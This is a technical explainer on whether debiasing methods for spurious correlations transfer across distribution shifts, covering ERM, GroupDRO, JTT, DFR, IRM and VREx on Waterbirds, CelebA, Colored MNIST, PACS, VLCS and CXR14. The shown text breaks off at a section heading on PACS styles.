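# PACS, VLCS and CXR14: Testing Whether Debiasing Methods Transfer Across Distribution Shifts

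## Distribution shift, spurious features and how models are scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "cow" or "collapsed lung". Engineers train it on labelled pictures, and it usually does well on new pictures that resemble them. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is tested or used on, and it often lowers accuracy. Part of this drop can come from the model's reliance on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Debiasing methods are training or retraining procedures meant to reduce that reliance. PACS, VLCS and CXR14 are image datasets with quite different shifts, so a method that helps with one may not help with the others.

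The usual example of a spurious feature is the background in photographs of cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran such photographs through ClarifAI, a commercial tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach scene with cows, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another beach picture, the tags included "mammal" but not "cow".

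Beery and colleagues also measured the effect on a larger scale with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a standard image network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from those sites and nine new ones in the same region. The network's top prediction was wrong for 19.06% of pictures at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Scenery does not explain all of it either. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, a slightly larger gap in relative terms. The crops still differ in lighting, camera and angle, and they keep some background, so a drop in accuracy between two places need not come from a single identifiable feature.

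Each camera site in that experiment is a domain, a set of examples from one source or in one style. Formally, a domain $d$ has its own probability distribution $P_d(x,y)$ over pictures $x$ and labels $y$. Domain generalisation means training a model on some domains so that it works on others.

A group is a finer division, made up of the examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. For example, two animals and two backgrounds make four groups, one of which is cows on sand. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) build their groups this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, so $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels and $|\mathcal{A}|$ values of the spurious feature give $|\mathcal{Y}|\times|\mathcal{A}|$ groups.

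Whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model will be used as well as on what is in the image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In medicine, a patient's sex can be a misleading shortcut for one diagnosis but a causal factor in another, such as breast cancer. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing sex from a breast cancer model would be undesirable.

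### Why ordinary training picks up spurious features

The baseline throughout this literature is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which is ordinary training that minimises the average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, the pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ are the $n$ training examples, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not distinguish causes from coincidences. If most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand, then parameters that make the model respond to green and beige lower the average penalty, and training moves towards them.

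A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes the point exact. Let $X_1$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $Y$, the quantity to predict, be $X_1$ plus further noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is only an effect of it. There are two training domains, one with $\sigma^2=10$ and one with $\sigma^2=20$. A least-squares fit on both features within one domain gives

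$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2,$$

which puts a weight of 0.91 on $X_2$ in one domain and 0.95 in the other. Pool the two in equal amounts, as ERM does, and the weights come out at 1/16 on the cause and 15/16 on the effect. The pooled rule has a mean squared error of about 0.94 in training. The causal rule, $\hat Y=X_1$, has an error of 15. By the only standard that ERM applies, the causal rule is sixteen times worse.

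If a faulty instrument fixes $X_2$ at one million in some new domain, the pooled rule's predictions are off by more than 900,000, while the causal rule does exactly as well as before. Relying on $X_2$ was still correct by ERM's criterion, training error, because $X_2$ was the better predictor in both training domains.

In photographs, group size and ease of learning also lead models to rely on spurious features. The average loss weights each group by its share of the data, and the exceptions to a spurious rule are rare by construction, so they carry little weight. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, the smallest group (waterbirds on land) has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model trained by ERM prioritizes a spurious feature when that feature correlates strongly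 with the label and is relatively easy to learn. A patch of green is presumably easier to learn than the outline of a cow.

Training a larger network for longer does not necessarily solve this problem, even if the network learns to classify the exceptions correctly. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds until they classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions. The ERM model classified only 60.0% of new pictures from the worst group correctly, because it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covered others like them.

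The standard check, testing on randomly held-out data, does not reliably reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. Random shuffling gives the training and test sets nearly the same mix of backgrounds, so a model that relies on grass does well on both. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling discards the record of each example's source, which researchers could have used to find which correlations vary between sources.

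### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Suppose we test a classifier on 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 480 | 475 | 99.0% |
| Cows on sand | 20 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Camels on sand | 470 | 461 | 98.1% |
| Camels on grass | 30 | 6 | 20.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 943 | 94.3% |

Average accuracy is the share of test pictures the model gets right, here 94.3%. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 5.0%. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test set and the model's accuracy on it is $a_g$, the average accuracy is $\sum_g p_g a_g$ and the worst-group accuracy is $\min_g a_g$.

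Real models come close to this. On Waterbirds, the ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. When they stopped training early, the average was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The averages differed by only 3.5 points, although accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, differed by 53 points.

Average accuracy depends on how common each group is. If all four groups in the table were equally common, the same classifier would score 55.5%. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the mix, and it is a lower bound on the average, because for any new shares $q_g$ that add up to one, $\sum_g q_g a_g$ cannot be lower than $\min_g a_g$. A model with good worst-group accuracy therefore keeps a good average under any mix of the groups, as long as the kind of picture inside each group does not change.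 The bound does not cover a charcoal drawing of a cow, which belongs to none of the four groups, and this limit matters a great deal for PACS.

The score has other weaknesses. Evaluators can compute it only if they know the spurious feature and label it in the test set. Small groups make it noisy, and in the table a single photograph accounts for five points. Improving it can also make other measures worse. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right). Worst-group accuracy is still the main score in work on debiasing. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, uses it as the primary metric and also reports average accuracy.

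### Scores for PACS, VLCS and CXR14

PACS and VLCS need a different score because their test pictures come from a domain absent from training. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven categories (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people) in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. VLCS is older and contains only photographs. Its four domains are the collections Pascal VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech 101 and SUN09, which differ in how their makers gathered and composed the pictures.

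The usual score on PACS and VLCS is leave-one-domain-out accuracy. Researchers train on three domains and test on the fourth, repeat this with each domain held out in turn, and average the four results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that ordinary ERM on PACS reached 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on art paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons, an average of 85.7%. This average can hide low accuracy on one domain, much as average accuracy across all examples can hide low accuracy on one group.

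Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is a rule for model selection, the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and checkpoints (saved stages of a training run). If sketches are the test domain, the researcher trains three models for each candidate setting, each on two of the other three styles (photos, paintings and cartoons), and averages their accuracies on the styles held back. The researcher then trains a final model on all three styles with the setting that had the best average, and uses the sketches only to test that model. This rule is sometimes confused with leave-one-domain-out accuracy, which a study can report even if it chose its settings another way.

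CXR14 is the NIH ChestX-ray14 dataset, which contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from Bethesda, Maryland. Since they all come from one source, researchers can't hold out a second hospital for testing, and the shifts have to come from subgroups within the dataset or from X-rays taken elsewhere. Plain accuracy is also a poor measure because most of the diseases are rare. Yang and colleagues report that 4.7% of the images are labeled with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so a model that never reports one is right 95.3% of the time.

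Researchers therefore prefer AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x^{+})>s(x^{-})\big)$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score and a tie counts as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5, as does the program that never reports a collapsed lung, since all its scores tie.

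AUC doesn't depend on how rare a disease is, but it can be high even when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Ye and colleagues describe pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens in scans from particular hospitals. If 90% of sick patients' scans and no healthy patients' scans had such a token, a classifier that used only the token would have an AUC of 0.95. Its AUC for distinguishing the sick patients without a token from healthy patients would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

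### Method transfer and model transfer

When people ask whether debiasing "transfers", they may mean either of two things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Method transfer means that an algorithm which helps on one benchmark also helps when someone uses it to train a new model on another, often with new group labels. A researcher with a new dataset needs this kind of transfer. Model transfer means that a debiased model keeps its advantage under a further shift without retraining, which matters to a hospital that installs a finished X-ray classifier. One kind can easily occur without the other. For example, GroupDRO, a debiasing method that trains on the loss of the worst group, could work well whenever someone retrains a model with the right groups, but a model it has trained to ignore the water behind birds could still fail to recognize a sketch of a bird.

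Most published claims are about methods. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports better worst-group accuracy for its method on seven benchmarks that span images, language, speech and medical scans. Such comparisons are only as reliable as their baselines, which are not always rerun. For example, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes its baseline results from the original papers wherever possible.

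Large comparisons disagree about how far a method's advantage on one dataset or shift extends to others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for many methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 algorithms and concluded that a model which improves on one shift tends to do well on others. For the debiasing methods, this finding is about the methods rather than individual trained models, despite the paper's wording, because the experiment trains on each shifted dataset separately.

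Bell and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric. Moving from worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to leave-one-domain-out accuracy on PACS changes both, and a method may lose its lead because of either change.

Evidence on model transfer is scarcer and comes largely from medicine. Yang and colleagues trained X-ray classifiers, many of them with debiasing methods, on data from one Boston source and tested them on images from five other collections, including CXR14. They checked whether models with smaller gaps in error rates between demographic groups on the Boston data also had smaller gaps on the other collections. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the correlation was negative, meaning that models with smaller gaps on the Boston data tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

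## Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST

Researchers developed many debiasing methods on datasets whose spurious feature they knew. In Waterbirds the feature is the background behind a bird, in CelebA it is a celebrity's gender, and in Colored MNIST it is the colour of a handwritten digit. Researchers chose how strongly the feature correlates with the label when they built Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, while in CelebA the correlation was already present in the real photographs.

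### Background, gender and ink colour

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting each bird out of its photograph in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasting it onto a scene from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

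| Group | Training pictures | Share | Accuracy using only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

Sagawa and colleagues give the total and the size of the smallest group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists all four sizes but attaches them to the wrong groups. Since the 56 pictures are waterbirds on land, the arrangement in the table is the only one that fits the 95% rule.

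The last column describes a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water. Its scores on the training counts are

$$\text{average}=\frac{3498+1057}{4795}=95.0\%,\qquad \text{worst group}=0\%.$$

The early-stopped ERM model from the previous section, with 6.7% worst-group accuracy, behaved much like this. ERM models are less extreme when researchers tune them for worst-group accuracy. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports one that correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only about 73% of the birds in each of the two mismatched groups.

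In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the background classifier would get half the pictures right. The published averages would not show this, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which would raise the classifier's average to 95.0%.

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces, and the task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond. The training set has 162,770 photographs, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387. Kirichenko and colleagues report shares of 44% non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men, so the three larger groups have roughly 71,600, 66,700 and 22,800 photographs.

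In CelebA, only about 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so a classifier that used gender alone could do no better than to answer "not blond" every time, which is right for 85% of the photographs. ERM reaches about 95% accuracy, so it must use the hair as well, and gender probably matters most when the hair is hard to judge. Liu and colleagues found that ERM recognised 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men.

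Sagawa and colleagues kept CelebA's official test split because they could not generate more images of blond men. The worst-group score is noisier as a result. For their tuned ERM models, the standard error was 3.7 percentage points on CelebA and 1.9 on Waterbirds.

Colored MNIST is a modified version of MNIST, a set of grey handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip a random 25% of the labels. They colour the images now labelled 1 red and those now labelled 0 green, then swap the colour for 20% of the images in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. A classifier that recognises every digit is right 75% of the time in every domain, while one that uses only colour is right 80%, 90% and 10% of the time in those three domains.

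The Colored MNIST recipe specifies only probabilities, and later papers give different image counts. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) lists 30,000 images in each training domain and 10,000 in the test domain. The settings in *Fishr* (2021) imply 25,000 per training domain. With that count, about 7,500 of the 50,000 training images have the less common colour for their label.

The shortcut in Colored MNIST is harder to avoid than the one in Waterbirds, where the bird itself determines the label. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does throughout the training data, so the most accurate rule for that data ignores the digit. ERM came close to that rule, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test domain.

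### Reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO

If someone has labelled the group of every training picture, the simplest remedy is to make the rare groups count for more. Group reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its group:

$$\hat\theta_w=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_{g_i}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad w_g=\frac{n}{n_g}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land gets as much weight in training as 62 landbirds on land. Group resampling has the same aim but draws training examples from each group with equal probability. Subsampling, a cruder version, discards pictures until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds pictures. After any of these changes, the background no longer predicts the kind of bird.

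Subsampling works surprisingly well even though it discards 95% of the data. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. It probably helps that the networks in these experiments start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so they do not have to learn to recognize birds from only 224 pictures.

Equal weights are only a heuristic, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Sagawa and colleagues also tried resampling on a language task with six groups, where it reached 64.8% worst-group accuracy, slightly below ERM's 66.4%.

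GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the fixed weights with a direct attack on the worst group's loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it computes the loss on an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\times\text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network with a gradient scaled by $q_g$, so groups with high losses come to have more effect on the updates. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

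Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, reweighting with some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as GroupDRO. The proof fails for neural networks because their losses are non-convex. The paper constructs a case with two examples in which GroupDRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

GroupDRO also needs strong regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Without it, a large network can bring every group's training loss close to zero, leaving little worst-group loss for GroupDRO to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained GroupDRO and ERM to convergence on CelebA, both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a strong penalty on large weights, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. Early stopping had a similar effect. Because small groups overfit more, Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$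 to each group's loss, with $C$ a tunable constant, which raised GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The method needs a group label for every training example, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption, but the labels need not be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was still 78.9%. However, lipstick is a close proxy for gender, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform when nobody has thought of the right feature.

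### Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

Just Train Twice, or JTT, tries to find the rare groups without training-set group labels. Liu and colleagues first train an ERM model for a limited number of passes $T$ and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$. They then train a second model from the start on the loss

$$\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big),$$

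in which each earlier mistake counts $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

The assumption is that the first model's mistakes fall mostly on exceptions to the spurious rule. On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the set, which implies that it held about 257 pictures. Some of the other pictures also helped. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because waterbirds of any kind are scarce in the training set. When Liu and colleagues swapped each picture in the error set for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work as approximate group reweighting, and the particular pictures it finds seem to matter little.

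JTT still depends on group labels in the validation set, the held-out data that researchers use to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the other settings. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below their ERM baseline on both. A small number of labels can be enough, as JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation pictures, but it reached only 76.0% with half as many.

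Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether an ERM network that relies on the background has failed to learn the bird. They trained a network with ERM on Waterbirds and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the ordinary test pictures. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%. Even when every training bird had the matching background, the network scored 94% on grey and 38.4% on ordinary pictures. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

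Their method, deep feature reweighting or DFR, changes only that layer:

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set.
2. Discard its final layer and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Take a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.
4. Fit a new final layer on it by logistic regression, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced data from the validation set. They kept all of its smallest group, drew the same number of examples from each of the others, and averaged the weights from ten such draws. DFR therefore needs no group labels for the training set, but it uses the validation labels more heavily than JTT does, to fit part of the model as well as to tune it. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labels should use them to find a better model. That seems right in practice, but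 the extra use of labels makes comparisons with JTT a little uneven.

DFR can work only if the earlier layers have kept the feature that matters. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a simple image (a handwritten 0 or 1) on top of a harder one. When the harder image was a car or truck and the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, they could not recover the harder feature reliably. They could recover it when the correlation was 99% or 95%, or when the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) observe in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They retrain on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

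### IRM and VREx

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (VREx) need training data from several domains but no labels for the spurious feature. They assume that the useful relation between features and label is the same across domains while the spurious relation varies.

The practical version of IRM by Arjovsky and colleagues minimizes

$$\sum_{d}\Big[R_d(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}R_d(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2\Big],$$

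where $\Phi$ is the network's output, $R_d$ is its average loss in domain $d$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If multiplying the output by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient there is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

Colored MNIST shows why this discourages the use of colour. Suppose a classifier outputs $+a$ for red and $-a$ for green, and the colour matches the label with probability $p$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

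$$\frac{\partial R_d}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}=a\,\big(\sigma(a)-p\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

For nonzero $a$, the gradient is zero only if $\sigma(a)=p$, meaning that the classifier's confidence equals its accuracy. Colour has $p=0.8$ in one training domain and $p=0.9$ in the other, so no single nonzero $a$ makes both gradients zero. The digit has $p=0.75$ in both domains, so $a=\ln 3$ makes both gradients zero.

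Whether IRM prefers the digit rule also depends on the sizes of the loss and penalty terms. The best colour rule for the pooled data has $\sigma(a)=0.85$, with losses of 0.51 and 0.34 in the two domains, while the digit rule has a loss of 0.56 in each. The colour rule's summed loss is lower by 0.28, so ERM favours it. The colour rule's two squared gradients add up to 0.015, so the digit rule has the lower IRM objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. According to *Fishr*, the IRM experiments used a $\lambda$ of about 91,000, found by a random search over 50 trials.

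IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test domain, where ERM scored 17.1%. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on grey digits, so that it could not use colour, scored 73.0%.

VREx penalizes differences between the losses themselves. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the domains' losses to the ordinary objective:

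$$\sum_{d}R_d(\theta)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

In the same example, the digit rule's two losses are equal, so their variance is zero. The colour rule's variance is about 0.0075, so the digit rule is better when $\beta$ is above roughly 37. Krueger and colleagues assume that the test domain differs from the training domains in the same directions as the training domains differ from one another, but perhaps by more.

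GroupDRO would not solve this problem if its groups were the two domains. The colour rule's loss on its worse domain is 0.51 and the digit rule's is 0.56, so minimizing the worst-domain loss still favours colour. GroupDRO would work if the groups were defined by label and colour, because the colour rule fails badly on groups whose colour is unusual for their label. Whether the algorithm removes a shortcut therefore depends on how researchers group the data.

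IRM's success on the original Colored MNIST has not carried over to every variant. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used another coloured MNIST with two colours per label, mixed 60:40 in one domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the two labels share no colours, colour identifies the label equally well in both domains, so IRM's objective does not penalise relying on it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also tests versions in which colour, rather than the digit, has the stable relation to the label, and IRM's failures are more evident there.

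According to Krueger and colleagues, VREx outperformed IRM on modified versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of inputs also changed between domains. However, VREx treats a domain with noisy labels the same as one the network has fitted badly, and may worsen predictions in other domains to make the losses equal. IRM has the advantage when some domains are inherently harder.

### Gains over ERM, then and now

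The original papers reported large improvements. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM and then for the new method, both from the same paper.

| Method | Reported by | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group resampling | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% → 88.0% | 47.8% → 83.3% |
| GroupDRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
| JTT | Liu and colleagues | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
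| DFR | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |

Most of the improvement on both datasets comes from balancing the groups, and plain resampling is enough to achieve it. The gains on Waterbirds are hard to compare across papers because the ERM baseline varies by 11 points. Average accuracy fell in every case, for example from 97.0% to 93.5% for GroupDRO on Waterbirds.

By 2022 Waterbirds left little room for further gains in accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a model with ERM on a version with no correlation between bird and background, its worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, slightly below DFR's on the standard version. Later methods can still improve on earlier ones by requiring less information.

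CHORD, a 2026 method by Li and colleagues, uses no labels for the bias. Like DFR, it keeps an ERM network's features fixed, but it replaces the group labels with evidence from several other pretrained networks. In each of these networks' feature spaces, it finds training examples that lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. It then checks whether suppressing the difference between those examples and the rest moves them back towards their own class in the original network, and retrains the final layer with more weight on the examples that move back. Li and colleagues report that CHORD has the highest worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks among the methods they compared that, unlike GroupDRO, use no labels for the bias.

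### How PACS, VLCS and CXR14 differ

In Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, researchers can name the one feature that is spuriously correlated with the label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners must know about a spurious correlation before they can define groups, even for a small validation set. In PACS, by contrast, a photograph and a sketch differ in colour, texture, background and outline, and no single label captures these differences. Similarly, the names of the four photo collections in VLCS do not identify the visual features that distinguish them.

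The training data of Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST also contains every combination of label and spurious feature, though the rarest in Waterbirds has only 56 images. But when sketches are the test domain in PACS, the training set has no sketched dogs, so $n_g=0$ and the weight $n/n_g$ is undefined. GroupDRO has no loss to increase for that group, JTT cannot find sketches among its training errors, and DFR would need sketches in its balanced dataset, which would defeat the purpose of holding them out.

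For the same reason, the test sets involve different kinds of shift. In Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, the test set keeps the training groups and at most changes their proportions, which is the kind of shift that worst-group accuracy covers. Even reversing the colours in Colored MNIST only changes the proportions, with 90% of the test images in groups that made up 15% of the training data. In PACS, a sketch belongs to none of the training groups, so a method that balances those groups won't necessarily help with it.

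Kirichenko and colleagues used DFR to make a network trained on ImageNet rely less on backgrounds, then tested it on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Accuracy improved only a little, and only when they used all 45,000 available retraining images. They explain that backgrounds are not the main difference between ImageNet and ImageNet-R. Retraining the last layer on a mix of ordinary ImageNet images and versions stripped of their normal texture also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R modestly, from 23.8% to 27.2%.

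IRM and VREx are easier to apply to PACS and VLCS because these datasets come divided into domains, and DomainBed later tested such methods on them. There is limited theoretical reason to expect the methods to help. Krueger and colleagues expect no benefit from IRM over ERM when only the appearance of the pictures changes and their correct labels stay the same. PACS seems close to that case, since a sketched dog is still a dog. VREx may do better, but it would push the losses on photographs and cartoons towards each other even if cartoons are simply harder to classify.

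CXR14 is closer to Waterbirds because its training data can include X-rays both with and without a given shortcut. But its labels name only diseases, so someone would have to discover the shortcut and mark it on at least some images before GroupDRO or DFR could use it.

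## PACS: objects across four image styles

PACS is named after its four image styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Before Li and colleagues published it in 2017, the most popular datasets for testing domain generalisation were VLCS and Office, which contain only photographs and whose domains differ mainly in camera type.

Li and colleagues doubted that such tests were of much practical use. Photographs are plentiful, so someone who needs a classifier for a new kind of photograph can usually collect examples and train on those. Sketches and paintings in a particular style are scarcer, and there may never be enough to train a good model. The older tests had also become too easy. On VLCS, an ordinary network trained on the pooled domains scored 72.0%, while the best earlier method designed for domain generalisation scored 68.6%. The comparison was a little uneven because the earlier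 methods used fixed, precomputed features.

PACS contains seven kinds of object that its sources had in common. Photographs came from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, and paintings and cartoons from Google Images. The counts below come from *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026).

| Style | Images | Smallest class | Largest class |
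|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | Giraffe, 182 | Person, 432 |
| Art painting | 2,048 | Guitar, 184 | Person, 449 |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | Guitar, 135 | Elephant, 457 |
| Sketch | 3,929 | House, 80 | Horse, 816 |

Li and colleagues also estimated the size of the shift by comparing a network's accuracy on a domain when it had trained on that domain and when it had trained only on the others. Accuracy dropped by an average of 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS.

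### A run with sketches held out

Suppose sketches are the test domain. The researcher starts with a network that already classifies ImageNet photographs, such as ResNet-50, and gives it a new final layer with seven outputs. The training data are the 6,062 photographs, paintings and cartoons, minus a share kept back for validation (a tenth, for Li and colleagues). In Chen and Seghouane's version, each training step uses 32 pictures from each training style. After 5,000 steps, the network has processed each picture about 80 times on average. It has processed each photograph more often than each cartoon because there are fewer photographs.

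The researcher then picks the settings with the best accuracy on the validation pictures, which are all photographs, paintings or cartoons, and tests the resulting network on all 3,929 sketches.

### Accuracy by style

Later papers usually quote the ERM results from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testing framework. With a ResNet-50, ERM's accuracy is 97.2% on photographs, 84.7% on art paintings, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches, averaging 85.5%. The network misclassifies about 47 photographs and 813 sketches, and its error rate is more than seven times as high on sketches as on photographs.

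The average weights each style equally, so the 1,670 photographs count as much as the 3,929 sketches. If every picture counted equally, accuracy would be 83.8%. The average over the three styles other than photographs is 81.6%, which is arguably more relevant because Li and colleagues considered photographs the least useful domain to hold out.

The ERM results in the first section, also from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, average 85.7%, only 0.2 points higher, but their accuracy is 3.4 points higher on paintings and 2.8 points lower on cartoons. Two methods with the same PACS average may therefore do well on different styles.

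Rare classes have little effect on the score for a single style. Only 80 of the sketches show houses, so a network that misclassified them all would lose two points on sketches and half a point on the overall average.

### What changes between styles

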